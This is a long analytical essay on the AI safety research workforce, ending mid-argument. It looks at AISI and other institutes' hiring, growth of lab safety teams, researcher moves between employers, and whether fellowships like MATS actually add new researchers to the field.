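AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas. Its other jobs, such as policy and operations, are open only to people who meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. These rules mostly limit those jobs to people with ties to Britain.

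Security vetting further narrows the pool of technical candidates. Not every job requires it, but the two more common checks usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the strictest level usually requires ten. A researcher moving from California may get a visa quickly but still have to wait two years for clearance. AISI therefore has a reason to fill its most sensitive posts with people who already live in Britain, including security specialists who have never worked on AI safety.

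Location also affects whom an institute can hire. In May 2024 AISI announced a San Francisco office, partly to reach researchers who live near the American labs. Its careers page now lists London and government offices in six other British cities as work locations, but all eight jobs on its October 2026 job board were in London.

The last obstacle is civil service procedure, which normally requires departments to recruit through fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI told the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, that the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it responded. The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission let AISI hire a small number of people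 without separate approval for each, within agreed limits on the type of role and the interviews, and raised that number as AISI reported back. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites this account as evidence that AISI brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than companies do. The Commission's page is good evidence about how AISI hired people quickly, but the Commission was describing its own success, and the page doesn't give the number of people hired this way or their previous jobs. Part of the case for the exemption was that the necessary skills could not be found elsewhere in government. If that's right, few of these technical recruits can have been career civil servants, and most must have come from companies, universities and nonprofits. That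 doesn't show whether they were already working on safety.

The exemption may also increase turnover, because the Commission describes exemptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period". Somebody hired on a fixed term has to find another job when it ends, and AISI's addition to the field is temporary unless that job is also in AI safety. Rules on the jobs officials may take after leaving government could deter lab researchers who expect to return to a lab. The Civil Service Commission published a review of those rules in November 2026 and recommended modernising them.

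### The United States and the European Union

The American institute followed a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. The Commerce Department set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, and its first chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, came from NIST. In April 2024, the department chose Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He was already an established specialist, so his appointment counts as a move between employers. He had founded the Alignment Research Center and, as the Taskforce noted when he joined its advisory board, had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI.

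Kelly left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Also in February, news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 recently hired staff. Nearly everyone at the institute was a recent hire, which left it unusually exposed to the cuts. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on security and American competitiveness. CAISI had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025. Even if all of them had been added researchers, they would have made up about 2% of the field as McAleese counted it.

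CAISI also has a smaller pool of candidates. US agencies can generally hire only citizens for ordinary civil service posts, and many researchers at American labs are foreign. AISI can offer a technical job to a Canadian or Indian researcher in San Francisco more easily than CAISI can.

The EU AI Office is large by comparison, but most of its staff don't work on AI safety. The European Commission said in May 2024 that the office would have more than 140 people. It built the office around its existing AI directorate, whose head, Lucilla Sioli, became head of the office. One of the office's five original units dealt with AI safety, and the others covered robotics, regulation, innovation and uses of AI for the public good. Because the total of 140 includes officials who already worked in the directorate and staff outside safety, it is a poor guide to how many safety specialists the Commission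 has hired. The office did advertise for technology specialists to help oversee the most capable models, and those posts could have brought in new people.

### Strain at AISI in 2026

Hogarth wrote in October 2023 that the Taskforce's hardest challenge had been persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. He blamed pay, the prestige of the leading AI companies, and the chance to learn there. By 2026 AISI had a reputation of its own, but keeping people had also become a problem.

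In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI staff had taken leave for mental health reasons or had sought professional counselling. *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026) summarised the story for a Korean newspaper. Four people familiar with the situation attributed the strain partly to intensive testing before model releases and to how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. Several people out of about 200 may not be an unusual rate for a demanding workplace, and the story includes no comparison with other employers.

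Burnout still affects the count. Someone on sick leave is still on the payroll, so AISI's headcount overstates how much work it can do. And if a specialist leaves a calmer job for AISI, burns out and quits the field, the field loses a researcher who would otherwise have stayed. The formula in the first section omits this loss because it assumes that people who change jobs remain in the field.

There is no sign that many advertised posts are unfilled. AISI's October job board had eight listings, four of which only invited expressions of interest. The other four were for an engineering lead, a senior software engineer on chemical and biological risks, a project lead on AI agents and a researcher to test models for misalignment. But the list could also be short because AISI doesn't advertise posts it has no hope of filling, or recruits for them privately.

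### Which jobs could draw in outsiders

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) job requirements give some idea of where its applicants came from. In one research advert, it selected for knowledge of AI safety research, evaluations, and the design and training of frontier models. Few people outside AI safety could meet all of these criteria, apart from capabilities researchers at AI companies and some academics. AISI's *Chief Research Officer* advert is stricter, requiring a significant body of original research on frontier AI. Nearly everyone qualified for that post who cares enough about safety to want it probably works in the field already.

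The director's post was much more open. AISI wanted someone who understood AI systems and their security risks, or who could show that they learned quickly, so an experienced official or a start-up founder could get the job.

Engineering and security posts may also bring new people into the field. In January 2024 WiredGov carried AISI's adverts for a software engineer and a chief information security officer alongside its research posts. Working at a company that runs secure computer systems gives people most of the experience they need for the security job, and they can also get most of the experience needed to build much of AISI's testing software outside AI safety. A virologist or a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems to find their weaknesses) can contribute to an evaluation team without a background in alignment, as long as colleagues know how to test the models.

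AISI therefore probably added many engineers, security specialists and policy staff to the field, but filled most of its senior alignment posts with movers. The size of its technical staff supports the first claim. If all 100 or more had been established safety researchers, they would equal more than a third of the 277 people in McAleese's technical count for 2022, and AISI would have had to take far more staff from other organisations than the previous section's figures show. But some of the engineers may have turned down a safety nonprofit to join AISI, which would make them movers.

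AISI may also have added researchers to the field without hiring them. Its Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams around the world, an average of roughly £450,000 each, which is enough to fund a researcher or two for a few years. A university group could use the money to hire a mathematician who had never worked on alignment, or to keep paying someone who already did. Neither would have to move to London or pass a security check, and a lab or nonprofit would need to replace someone only if the group recruited from it.

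## Hiring by AI companies and nonprofits

AI companies and nonprofits publish less about their hiring than AISI did, and most of the available figures are growth rates. Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a large fellowship programme that trains people for these employers. In the January 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. Both rates are far above the 16–26% a year estimated earlier for technical safety work as a whole.

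### How fast the teams grew

The table also uses two other sources. McAleese's lists give Anthropic's technical safety staff in 2022 and 2025. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's artificial general intelligence (AGI) Safety and Alignment Team, which works on extreme risks from future AI systems, reported its own growth.

| Team | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all technical safety staff | 2022 to 2025 | 15 to 40 FTEs, about 39% a year |
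| Anthropic, alignment science | As of January 2026 | 200% a year |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | 2023 | 39% |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | January to August 2024 | 37% |
| FAR.AI | As of January 2026 | 100% a year |
| MATS | Since it began | 100% a year |

DeepMind's team put its size in 2024 at 30 to 50 people, depending on whom you include. Given its growth rates, it had gained roughly 14 to 24 people since the start of 2023.

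Kidd's figure for Anthropic needs more care. If Anthropic's team had tripled every year from 15 people in 2022, it would have had 405 by 2025, which is more than Olson's broad estimate for four companies combined. Either the tripling began recently or Kidd, who added that the team was trying to scale fast, was partly describing a plan. He was also speaking off the cuff while MATS was taking applications, and MATS benefits if people believe there are jobs afterward. But he talks to the hiring managers, and McAleese's figure of 40 may well be too low, as several of his other figures were.

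If Kidd is right and the pace lasts, a team of 20 that tripled each year for two years would need 160 more people. McAleese counted only 105 safety and governance staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind combined, so growth like that can't come mainly from labs hiring each other's safety staff. Shrinking organisations couldn't supply it either, because the technical organisations in McAleese's 2022 list, excluding Anthropic and Apart Research, lost 25 FTEs in total over three years.

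Kidd also mentioned a manager on the Anthropic team with 18 direct reports. This is consistent with the team hiring junior people much faster than it could find people to lead them. Junior people are less likely to come from another safety employer.

### What happened to the posts that movers left

Most of the evidence that new jobs move researchers between employers is about well-known individuals. The eight people below already worked on AI safety, so hiring them added no researchers to the field unless they would otherwise have left it.

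| Person | From | To | Old post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Team closed |
| John Schulman, 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Evan Hubinger, 2023 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Anthropic | Institute later gave up technical research |
| Sam Bowman | New York University | Anthropic | Research group closed in 2024 |
| Joe Carlsmith, 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | Unknown |
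| Joe Benton, 2026 | Anthropic | METR | Unknown |
| Josh Engels, 2026 | Google DeepMind | METR | Unknown, but the team was hiring |
| Ryan Greenblatt, 2026 | Redwood Research | METR | Unknown |

The last column contains no confirmed refills, but this is weak evidence that employers don't refill posts, because journalists write about labs closing teams, while labs usually don't announce that they have replaced a researcher.

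OpenAI is the clearest case of a company closing a safety team. In 2023 it created the Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team's leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. When he left, Leike criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and he then joined Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). He now co-leads the alignment science team whose growth Kidd described. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over its alignment research after Leike left, and within three months he had joined Anthropic too.

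Many safety researchers below the leadership level also left OpenAI. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that spring, estimated that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. If a researcher went from a post that OpenAI closed to a new one at Anthropic, the total number of safety researchers stayed the same.

Anthropic's posts may still have added some researchers. Leike and others left OpenAI because they objected to its conduct, and they might have resigned even without another safety job to go to. Leike could surely have found other safety work, but some of the others might not have.

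The answer also depends on the date. In late 2024, OpenAI seemed to have permanently lost about half of these staff. By March 2026, Olson put the number of people focused on safety at OpenAI at about 200. Olson's category is much broader than Kokotajlo's, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI may have added many safety jobs without restoring the ones it closed.

Some moves from nonprofits and universities to labs also came shortly before or after a closure. Hubinger joined Anthropic in 2023, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped doing technical research the following year. Bowman's group at New York University closed after he went to Anthropic. A university group built around one professor usually can't survive the professor's departure, so Bowman's move probably caused that closure. The institute, however, stopped its technical research because its leaders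 had come to think it was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Moves out of funders are hard to classify. Carlsmith already did research at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so his move was only a change of employer. But Ajeya Cotra, who is now on METR's technical staff, managed grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy. Grantmaking isn't AI safety work as defined here, so a grantmaker who becomes a researcher can raise the count by one, even though Cotra was not new to the field. Such a move also leaves the field with one fewer experienced grantmaker.

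### The moves to METR in 2026

METR's staff page lists Benton, Engels and Greenblatt. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that he doubted politicians would restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies could see how far it had got. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible. The post doesn't mention a successor.

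Engels left DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team at about the same time. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He could easily have stayed in AI research, and probably in safety, so he is a fairly clear case of someone who moved between employers. Greenblatt was still at Redwood Research in January, when the host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution listed him among the MATS mentors who had been guests.

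DeepMind was in a good position to replace Engels. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) had advertised several jobs on his team, without distinguishing new posts from replacements. The chain could end with another hire like Engels, who was a PhD student working on interpretability before DeepMind hired him, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. If DeepMind now hires a PhD student who would otherwise have worked on advertising systems, METR's post will have indirectly added a researcher to the field.

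Greenblatt may be harder to replace, because he was one of Redwood's best-known researchers and Redwood is much smaller than DeepMind. Redwood could advertise his post and still not find anyone able to do the same work.

METR's hiring could also keep people in the field who don't want to stay at a frontier lab. Benton described former colleagues who felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they left, but they might take part in enormous harm if they stayed. Some of them would presumably leave AI altogether if the labs were the only employers, though nobody has counted how many. Leaving a lab may also harm a researcher's career less than it used to, because Anthropic has promised independent evaluators the same access to its models as its own employees have.

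Beth Barnes founded METR after working at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. McAleese counted 31 technical FTEs at METR in 2025. Even if OpenAI never replaced Barnes, her departure led to many more jobs than the one she left. Her case is unusual, but counting her only as someone who changed employers would miss most of her effect on the size of the field.

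### Recruits from outside the field

METR has also hired people with no previous job in AI safety. Thomas Broadley spent four and a half years as a web developer at Faire, an online wholesale marketplace (METR, *Thomas Broadley*). Neev Parikh, another member of METR's technical staff, previously worked at the payments company Stripe (MATS, *Neev Parikh*). Both had skills that METR needs to build and run tests of AI models and that most software companies also want. Of METR's known hires, they are therefore the most likely to have increased the number of people working in AI safety, unless they had already decided to switch and would have found another job in the field.

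Other METR staff came from inside the field. Megan Kinniment had worked with the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute before joining, according to METR's *Megan Kinniment*. Josh Clymer, who was at METR in 2024, had been a project manager at the Center for AI Safety, according to METR's *Josh Clymer*. These profiles can't support an estimate of the share of outsiders because there are too few of them and prominent people are easier to trace.

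Short biographies can also omit earlier safety work. Joel Becker spent two years making AI safety grants at Manifund, a charitable funder, before he joined METR. His biography on METR's website gives his background only as academic economics, so anyone who classified staff from the website would wrongly count him as new to AI safety.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its hiring between March and June 2026 without naming the people hired. METR recruited researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit. The researchers may already have been working on safety. METR also gave permanent jobs to some of the contractors who maintained its infrastructure. If these contractors already worked there full time, making them employees added nobody to the field, though it may have kept some of them from leaving.

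DeepMind's advert is the best evidence that a lab's safety team will consider outsiders. Farquhar and Shah wrote that applicants needn't be experienced researchers, because some of the jobs depend more on engineering. They asked applicants who hadn't worked on extreme AI risks to explain why they wanted to change field. An earlier advert from 2025 was also open to strong software engineers with some background in machine learning. But the team wants people who already accept that AGI could arrive soon and might threaten human survival. An engineer who has thought about this enough to convince the interviewers may have been planning to enter the field anyway. The adverts also don't show how many career changers got jobs.

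DeepMind's researchers also help people enter the field before anyone hires them. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar said their team had advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. Many of the people they advised now work full time on safety, at DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI and elsewhere. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and some of its fellows have become employees. A lab takes less risk when it hires someone it has supervised for months than when it hires a stranger. When a fellow joins the lab, it is hard to say whether the fellowship or the job added the researcher, since either alone might not have been enough.

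### Transfers inside companies

The least visible additions are probably people who take up safety work without changing employer. Shah and Farquhar describe this happening at Google. In August 2024, their team did much of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its models. By July 2026, many teams across the company were involved. Security engineers, for example, had helped build systems that monitor the AI agents Google uses internally.

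An internal transfer affects the vacancy chain differently from a hire. When an engineer at Google moves from a product team to a safety team, the old post was never part of the field, so refilling it doesn't change the number of people in the field. If the engineer would otherwise have stayed on the product team, the field has gained one person and the chain ends.

The number of such transfers is hard to estimate. A security engineer who spends one day a week on monitoring AI agents is a fifth of an FTE, and the work may not count at all if its main aim is to stop ordinary data theft. DeepMind's own estimate for a single team ranged from 30 to 50 depending on what was counted, and it predates the involvement of many other teams. Internal transfers may have added more people than all the documented hires, or most of them may be a few hours a week of existing security work under a new name.

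### Why resignations get more coverage than arrivals

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the announcement had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024. A week after the resignation, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME cover story, used it as a starting point.

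But Coxon hadn't worked on a safety team. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the resignation post, in which Coxon described three years of research on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from very large amounts of text. The most famous departure of the year therefore didn't reduce the number of safety researchers. If Coxon later takes a safety job, the field could gain a researcher.

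Safety researchers who resign in protest get attention for similar reasons. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) covered the departures of Engels and a DeepMind colleague, Bilal Chughtai, under a headline about two researchers quitting and sounding the alarm. Researchers who leave this way usually have inside knowledge, criticise a famous company and explain their decision publicly, so a journalist already has most of the story. Famous recruits also get announcements, as Irving did at AISI, while a web developer who joins a nonprofit gets a short profile on its website.

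This can badly mislead readers. If safety teams hired 10 established specialists and 30 outsiders, and the press covered five of the specialists but only one of the outsiders, readers would conclude that about 83% of new jobs go to people already in the field. The real figure would be 25%. These numbers are invented, but a list of famous names like the one above is subject to the same problem.

### The wider competition for AI researchers

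Most of the data on movement between labs cover AI researchers and engineers in general. Nolan cites 2025 figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire, in which engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost 11 to 1. These ratios show the direction of movement but not the amount, since 8 moves against 1 and 800 against 100 give the same ratio.

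Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% had gone to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki doesn't separate safety staff from everyone else, and even Olson's broad estimate of 373 safety staff at four companies is less than 2% of the size of Zeki's sample. Safety researchers could therefore move very differently from their colleagues without noticeably changing these percentages.

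Zeki's data are more useful for judging whether labs replace the people they lose. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind hired about two people in these jobs for every one who left, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. The ratios for 2025 were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. So even the lab that Nolan describes as losing the contest hired more people than it lost. This suggests that r, the chance that an employer reopens a mover's old post, is usually high at frontier labs. But a lab that loses a safety researcher can instead hire someone to make its models more capable, so the company can grow while the safety field shrinks.

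Comparing growth rates shows roughly whether labs favoured safety as they expanded. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. DeepMind's safety team grew faster than the lab's average in 2023 and 2024. McAleese's figures imply that Anthropic's safety staff grew much more slowly than its other research staff, but the tripling that Kidd reports would mean they grew faster.

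A move between labs can take someone out of the field. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Lilian Weng was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, and cited a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to improve AI. Weng had led safety work at OpenAI until 2024, so if that report is right, she is rejoining the company without returning to the field. Data on general mobility would show only a move between rivals. A lab may also add someone to the field by hiring a rival's pretraining researcher for its safety team.

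Axios described the labs as hiring from the same small pool. That is a fair description of the competition for people who know how to train the most capable models, but not every safety job requires that experience. DeepMind's team would consider an engineer who had never done research, and METR hired a web developer. The wider competition probably affects safety teams most when they want someone capabilities teams also want. Noncompete clauses could also slow moves between employers. According to Nolan, DeepMind reportedly stops some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while continuing to pay them. If a safety researcher were bound by such a clause, the vacancy chain would take up to a year longer. Engels started at METR about three weeks after leaving DeepMind, perhaps because a nonprofit evaluator isn't a rival.

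### What a complete record of moves would need

A complete dataset would have to follow posts as well as people. It would record when each AI safety post opened, when it was filled and when it closed, including part-time posts and posts that companies fill internally. It would also record each hire's last job, whether that job was AI safety work, and what the old employer did with the vacancy. Researchers could then follow each chain of vacancies to its end. They would also need to track people who left the field, because otherwise a team that only replaced its leavers would appear to have grown.

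Archived staff pages could supply a rough version of the first part. A researcher could randomly sample 200 people who joined safety teams since 2023, look beyond their official biographies to check their career histories, and ask their old employers what happened after they left. Random sampling would remove the bias towards famous people, but it would miss internal transfers and unlisted staff.

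None of this would show what people would have done without the job. Employers could ask new recruits which other offers they had, but people aren't always good at judging what they would have done. A better check would be to follow the finalists who narrowly missed out. If 70 of 100 rejected finalists were working in AI safety a year later, most of the people hired would probably have found other safety work too. If only 20 were, the jobs probably made a large difference. The comparison is imperfect because the people hired were presumably stronger candidates and would have had better alternatives. Several employers would also need to pool their records, since some have few finalists. DeepMind's team, for example, invites only a very small number of applicants to its last round of interviews.

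## What training programmes add

Fellowships have become the default way into AI safety research, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, so when DeepMind or METR hires a former fellow, the programme that trained them may deserve part of the credit for adding a researcher. But if the fellow would have found a safety job anyway, the programme added nobody, though it can still count the hire as a success. MATS is the best programme to examine, because it is the largest and publishes more about its results than most.

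### From application to job

MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers from labs, government institutes and nonprofits, who volunteer as mentors. It had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to Cognitive Revolution, and about 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) records what happened to the 2,203 people who applied for those places. (It belongs to a set of analyses that names no author or publisher. The set uses MATS's internal records and its purpose was to help design the next intake, so MATS staff or contractors almost certainly produced it.)

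Applicants to MATS first described their background and motivation, and a language model screened out the roughly 10% who were the clearest mismatches. Language models then scored the rest. On the experimental research track, which attracted the most applicants, half of the score was for research skill and the rest for technical and soft skills. The remaining 804 people applied to individual mentors, who invited 519 to a test or interview and ranked the 189 they would accept. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

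Applications take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application for the previous cohort, including 13 hours on individual mentors' questions and five on tests.

The MATS summer programme lasted 12 weeks and offered each fellow $15,000 and a $12,000 computing budget, along with housing, meals and a research manager. Fellows work on a research project under a mentor, and about three quarters continue in a funded extension of six to twelve months. Most then need a job somewhere else, although MATS now runs a salaried residency for up to 30 researchers a year.

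Introductory courses are shorter and mostly teach existing material. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists ARENA, a four-to-five-week London bootcamp where engineers learn the skills that research fellowships expect. Its curriculum is free online, so a determined engineer can learn it without getting a place.

Fellowships run by labs involve much the same work as MATS. In one project, Anthropic's fellows showed that a model can pass a preference for owls to another model through lists of numbers. The main difference is that the lab chooses its fellows, supervises them and decides whom to keep, whereas most MATS fellows have to convince a separate employer to hire them. According to Larkin, Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. Anthropic reported that more than 40% of its first cohort joined the company full time.

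### How many people finish fellowships

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and no other estimate covers all such fellowships. Its author, Weronika Żurek, doesn't show how she reached the figure. She had been around AI safety for only four months when she published it, and she warned that much of her evidence came from a few people and organisations, especially Kidd and MATS. If each of MATS's three 2026 cohorts had 120 fellows, MATS would account for about a sixth of the total. The rest would have to come from many other programmes, some of them part-time or remote.

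The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the size of the field. McAleese counted about 600 technical FTEs in 2025. At the 16–26% annual growth estimated earlier, that workforce would gain 100 to 160 people a year, plus replacements for anyone who left. Doubling McAleese's count to allow for people he missed would raise the gain to about 310 at most. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found technical safety jobs, the field would gain 1,600. So either the field is now growing much faster, or most people who finish a fellowship don't soon become additional paid safety researchers. Some already worked in the field, some return to a degree, and others presumably give up or keep applying.

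Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* collected 647 profiles of people who had attended at least one of nine programmes, and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. Of the 218 MATS fellows in the data, 33 had done another fellowship before MATS and 15 did one afterwards. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 8 had done one before and 17 did one afterwards. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes a ladder of fellowships from introductory to advanced, and some people clearly climb it. But people don't always move from ERA to MATS. One person in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) had a PhD in alignment and had already completed both MATS and LASR Labs, a London research programme.

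If each of the 139 people who did more than one fellowship did exactly two, Clay's 647 people would account for 786 completed fellowships, and adding up the programmes' totals over the years would overstate the number of people by about a fifth. The true overlap may be larger, because Clay used LinkedIn, where people are less likely to list their less prestigious programmes. Repeat attendance also inflates the programmes' combined success, because if someone attends ERA, then MATS, and then joins a lab, both programmes can count the same job.

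### Where MATS alumni went

In early to mid 2024, MATS asked everyone from its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, what they were doing. It got 72 answers, a response rate of 46%. Of those who answered, 78% did alignment work and 1.4%, or one person, worked on making AI more capable. (Two more alumni reported capabilities work in September, too late for the statistics.)

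The 46% response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 72 answered. Of those who answered, 56 (78%) did alignment work. The share of all alumni in the field depends on what the other 85 were doing.

| If this many non-respondents worked on alignment | Alumni in the field | Share of all 157 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 85 | 56 | 36% |
| Half | 99 | 63% |
| The same share as respondents | 122 | 78% |
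| All 85 | 141 | 90% |

The extremes are unlikely, but 78% may well be too high, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. The 78% also includes 29% who were doing independent research. Some of them had grants, but others may have been unpaid, and unpaid research isn't AI safety work as defined here. The remaining 49%, or 35 people, had jobs or internships. Counting only these 35 lowers the bounds to 22% and 76%.

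MATS later announced that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. If that held for the 157 people above, about 70 of the 85 who didn't answer (82%) would have to be in the field, a slightly higher share than among respondents. That is possible. The later figure covers more cohorts, graduates had longer to find jobs, and MATS had said it was also researching where each graduate worked, usually from public information. But the figure is MATS's own, and its definition of AI safety and security may be broader than the one used here.

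Clay also estimated roughly 80%, for alumni of all nine fellowships. This estimate adds only limited support, because Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work and called the judgements "eyeballing". The LinkedIn profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and those who list an AI safety fellowship there are probably more likely than other alumni to have stayed in the field. Żurek thought the true share across all advanced fellowships was unlikely to be much above 80% and might well be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes.

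### What alumni say MATS gave them

MATS's 2025 survey asked alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 answered. Their answers included 32 mentions of research or technical skill, 30 of a stronger résumé, 24 of professional connections, 21 of a mentor's reference and 13 of individual support from MATS staff.

The written summary ranks connections and résumés above skill, but the table puts skill first. The summary makes more sense if it groups résumés, connections and references, which together have 75 mentions, although one person could give several answers. All three can help someone get hired without making them better at research. They can still be useful to employers, who learn things from a mentor's reference that they can't learn from a résumé.

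The frontier-lab figures in the same analysis are also probably wrong and are best ignored. Its percentages for the employers of 106 respondents work out to about 86 people who worked at a frontier lab and about 101 who worked at an AI safety organisation. Someone on a lab's safety team might count as both, but 86 people would be most of the 105 safety and governance staff McAleese counted at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic combined. The summary also describes 50–80% or more of respondents as working at safety nonprofits and companies.

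The survey was also voluntary, and MATS itself recommends treating the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. About a third of the 106 were from the summer 2025 intake, so they were still in the programme or had only just finished.

### Training and selection

A training programme's alumni can be impressive because it taught them new abilities, or because it selected people who already had those abilities or were already entering the field. A programme that taught nothing would still have impressive alumni if it chose its fellows well.

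Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later, and 65 of them would have done so anyway. The 65 is invented, and nobody knows the real number for any fellowship. The programme can advertise a success rate of 80%, but it has added only 15 people to the field. MATS put the cost of each extra fellow at $40,800. At that price, the programme spends $51,000 for each fellow who works in the field and $272,000 for each person it added.

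There are good reasons to think that a large share of MATS fellows would have entered AI safety without the programme, because many were already committed to the field. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done that winter instead, and let them choose several options. According to its retrospective, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% chose it with one, and 21% chose working at a technology company outside alignment. In the 2024 alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have attended without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into the field. That seems right, although someone willing to work unpaid for two months may still lack the skills or contacts to get hired.

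MATS's application process favours people who are already involved in AI safety. According to its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), the summer 2026 form asked applicants which AI safety courses and organisations they knew and how long they had been engaged with the subject. MATS also scored how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. References from AI safety organisations predicted whether mentors would want an applicant better than other references did. A programme has good reasons to favour committed people, since they are more likely to stay in the field, but they are also more likely to have entered it without the programme.

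Rejected applicants often persist, too. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 567 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. These returning applicants made up nearly half (86 of 188) of the people whom mentors ranked and whose application history is known. Many people who eventually get into MATS have therefore been rejected at least once and gained experience before reapplying. Some of the applicants MATS never accepts presumably enter the field by other routes.

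MATS has also become much harder to get into. It says it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Its fellows are probably stronger as a result, but stronger applicants also have better alternatives, so the programme could be placing more of its fellows in jobs while changing fewer careers.

Kidd partly disagreed in a reply to Thomas-Walters, arguing that MATS pays less and has less prestige than a full-time job at an institute or nonprofit, so anyone who could get such a job immediately would presumably take it. This is a fair point about what fellows could have done at the time, but it is weaker evidence of what they could have done over the following year. Kidd also said that the main aim is to get people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that MATS doesn't need to be the only reason somebody gets hired. Someone who enters the field a year earlier because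 of MATS adds only that year of work, but people who expect dangerous AI within a few years will value that year highly.

Most of the evidence for training comes from alumni. In the 2024 survey, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Of those who had published research, 78% thought a publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme, but the figure is hard to use because it combines those two answers. One person wrote that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research. Another thought they would have become a better engineer if they had stayed in their old job.

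Such answers are partly guesswork, and the most convincing cases involve founders. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research company Apollo Research, has said the company almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. MATS counts about 10% of its pre-2025 alumni as co-founders of active safety organisations. A new organisation creates jobs for other people, so a few cases like Apollo could do more to increase the size of the field than dozens of ordinary placements.

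### When a trained person adds a researcher

A fellowship doesn't necessarily make the field larger, even if it brings in someone who would never have entered without it. Thomas-Walters notes that it also matters whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good.

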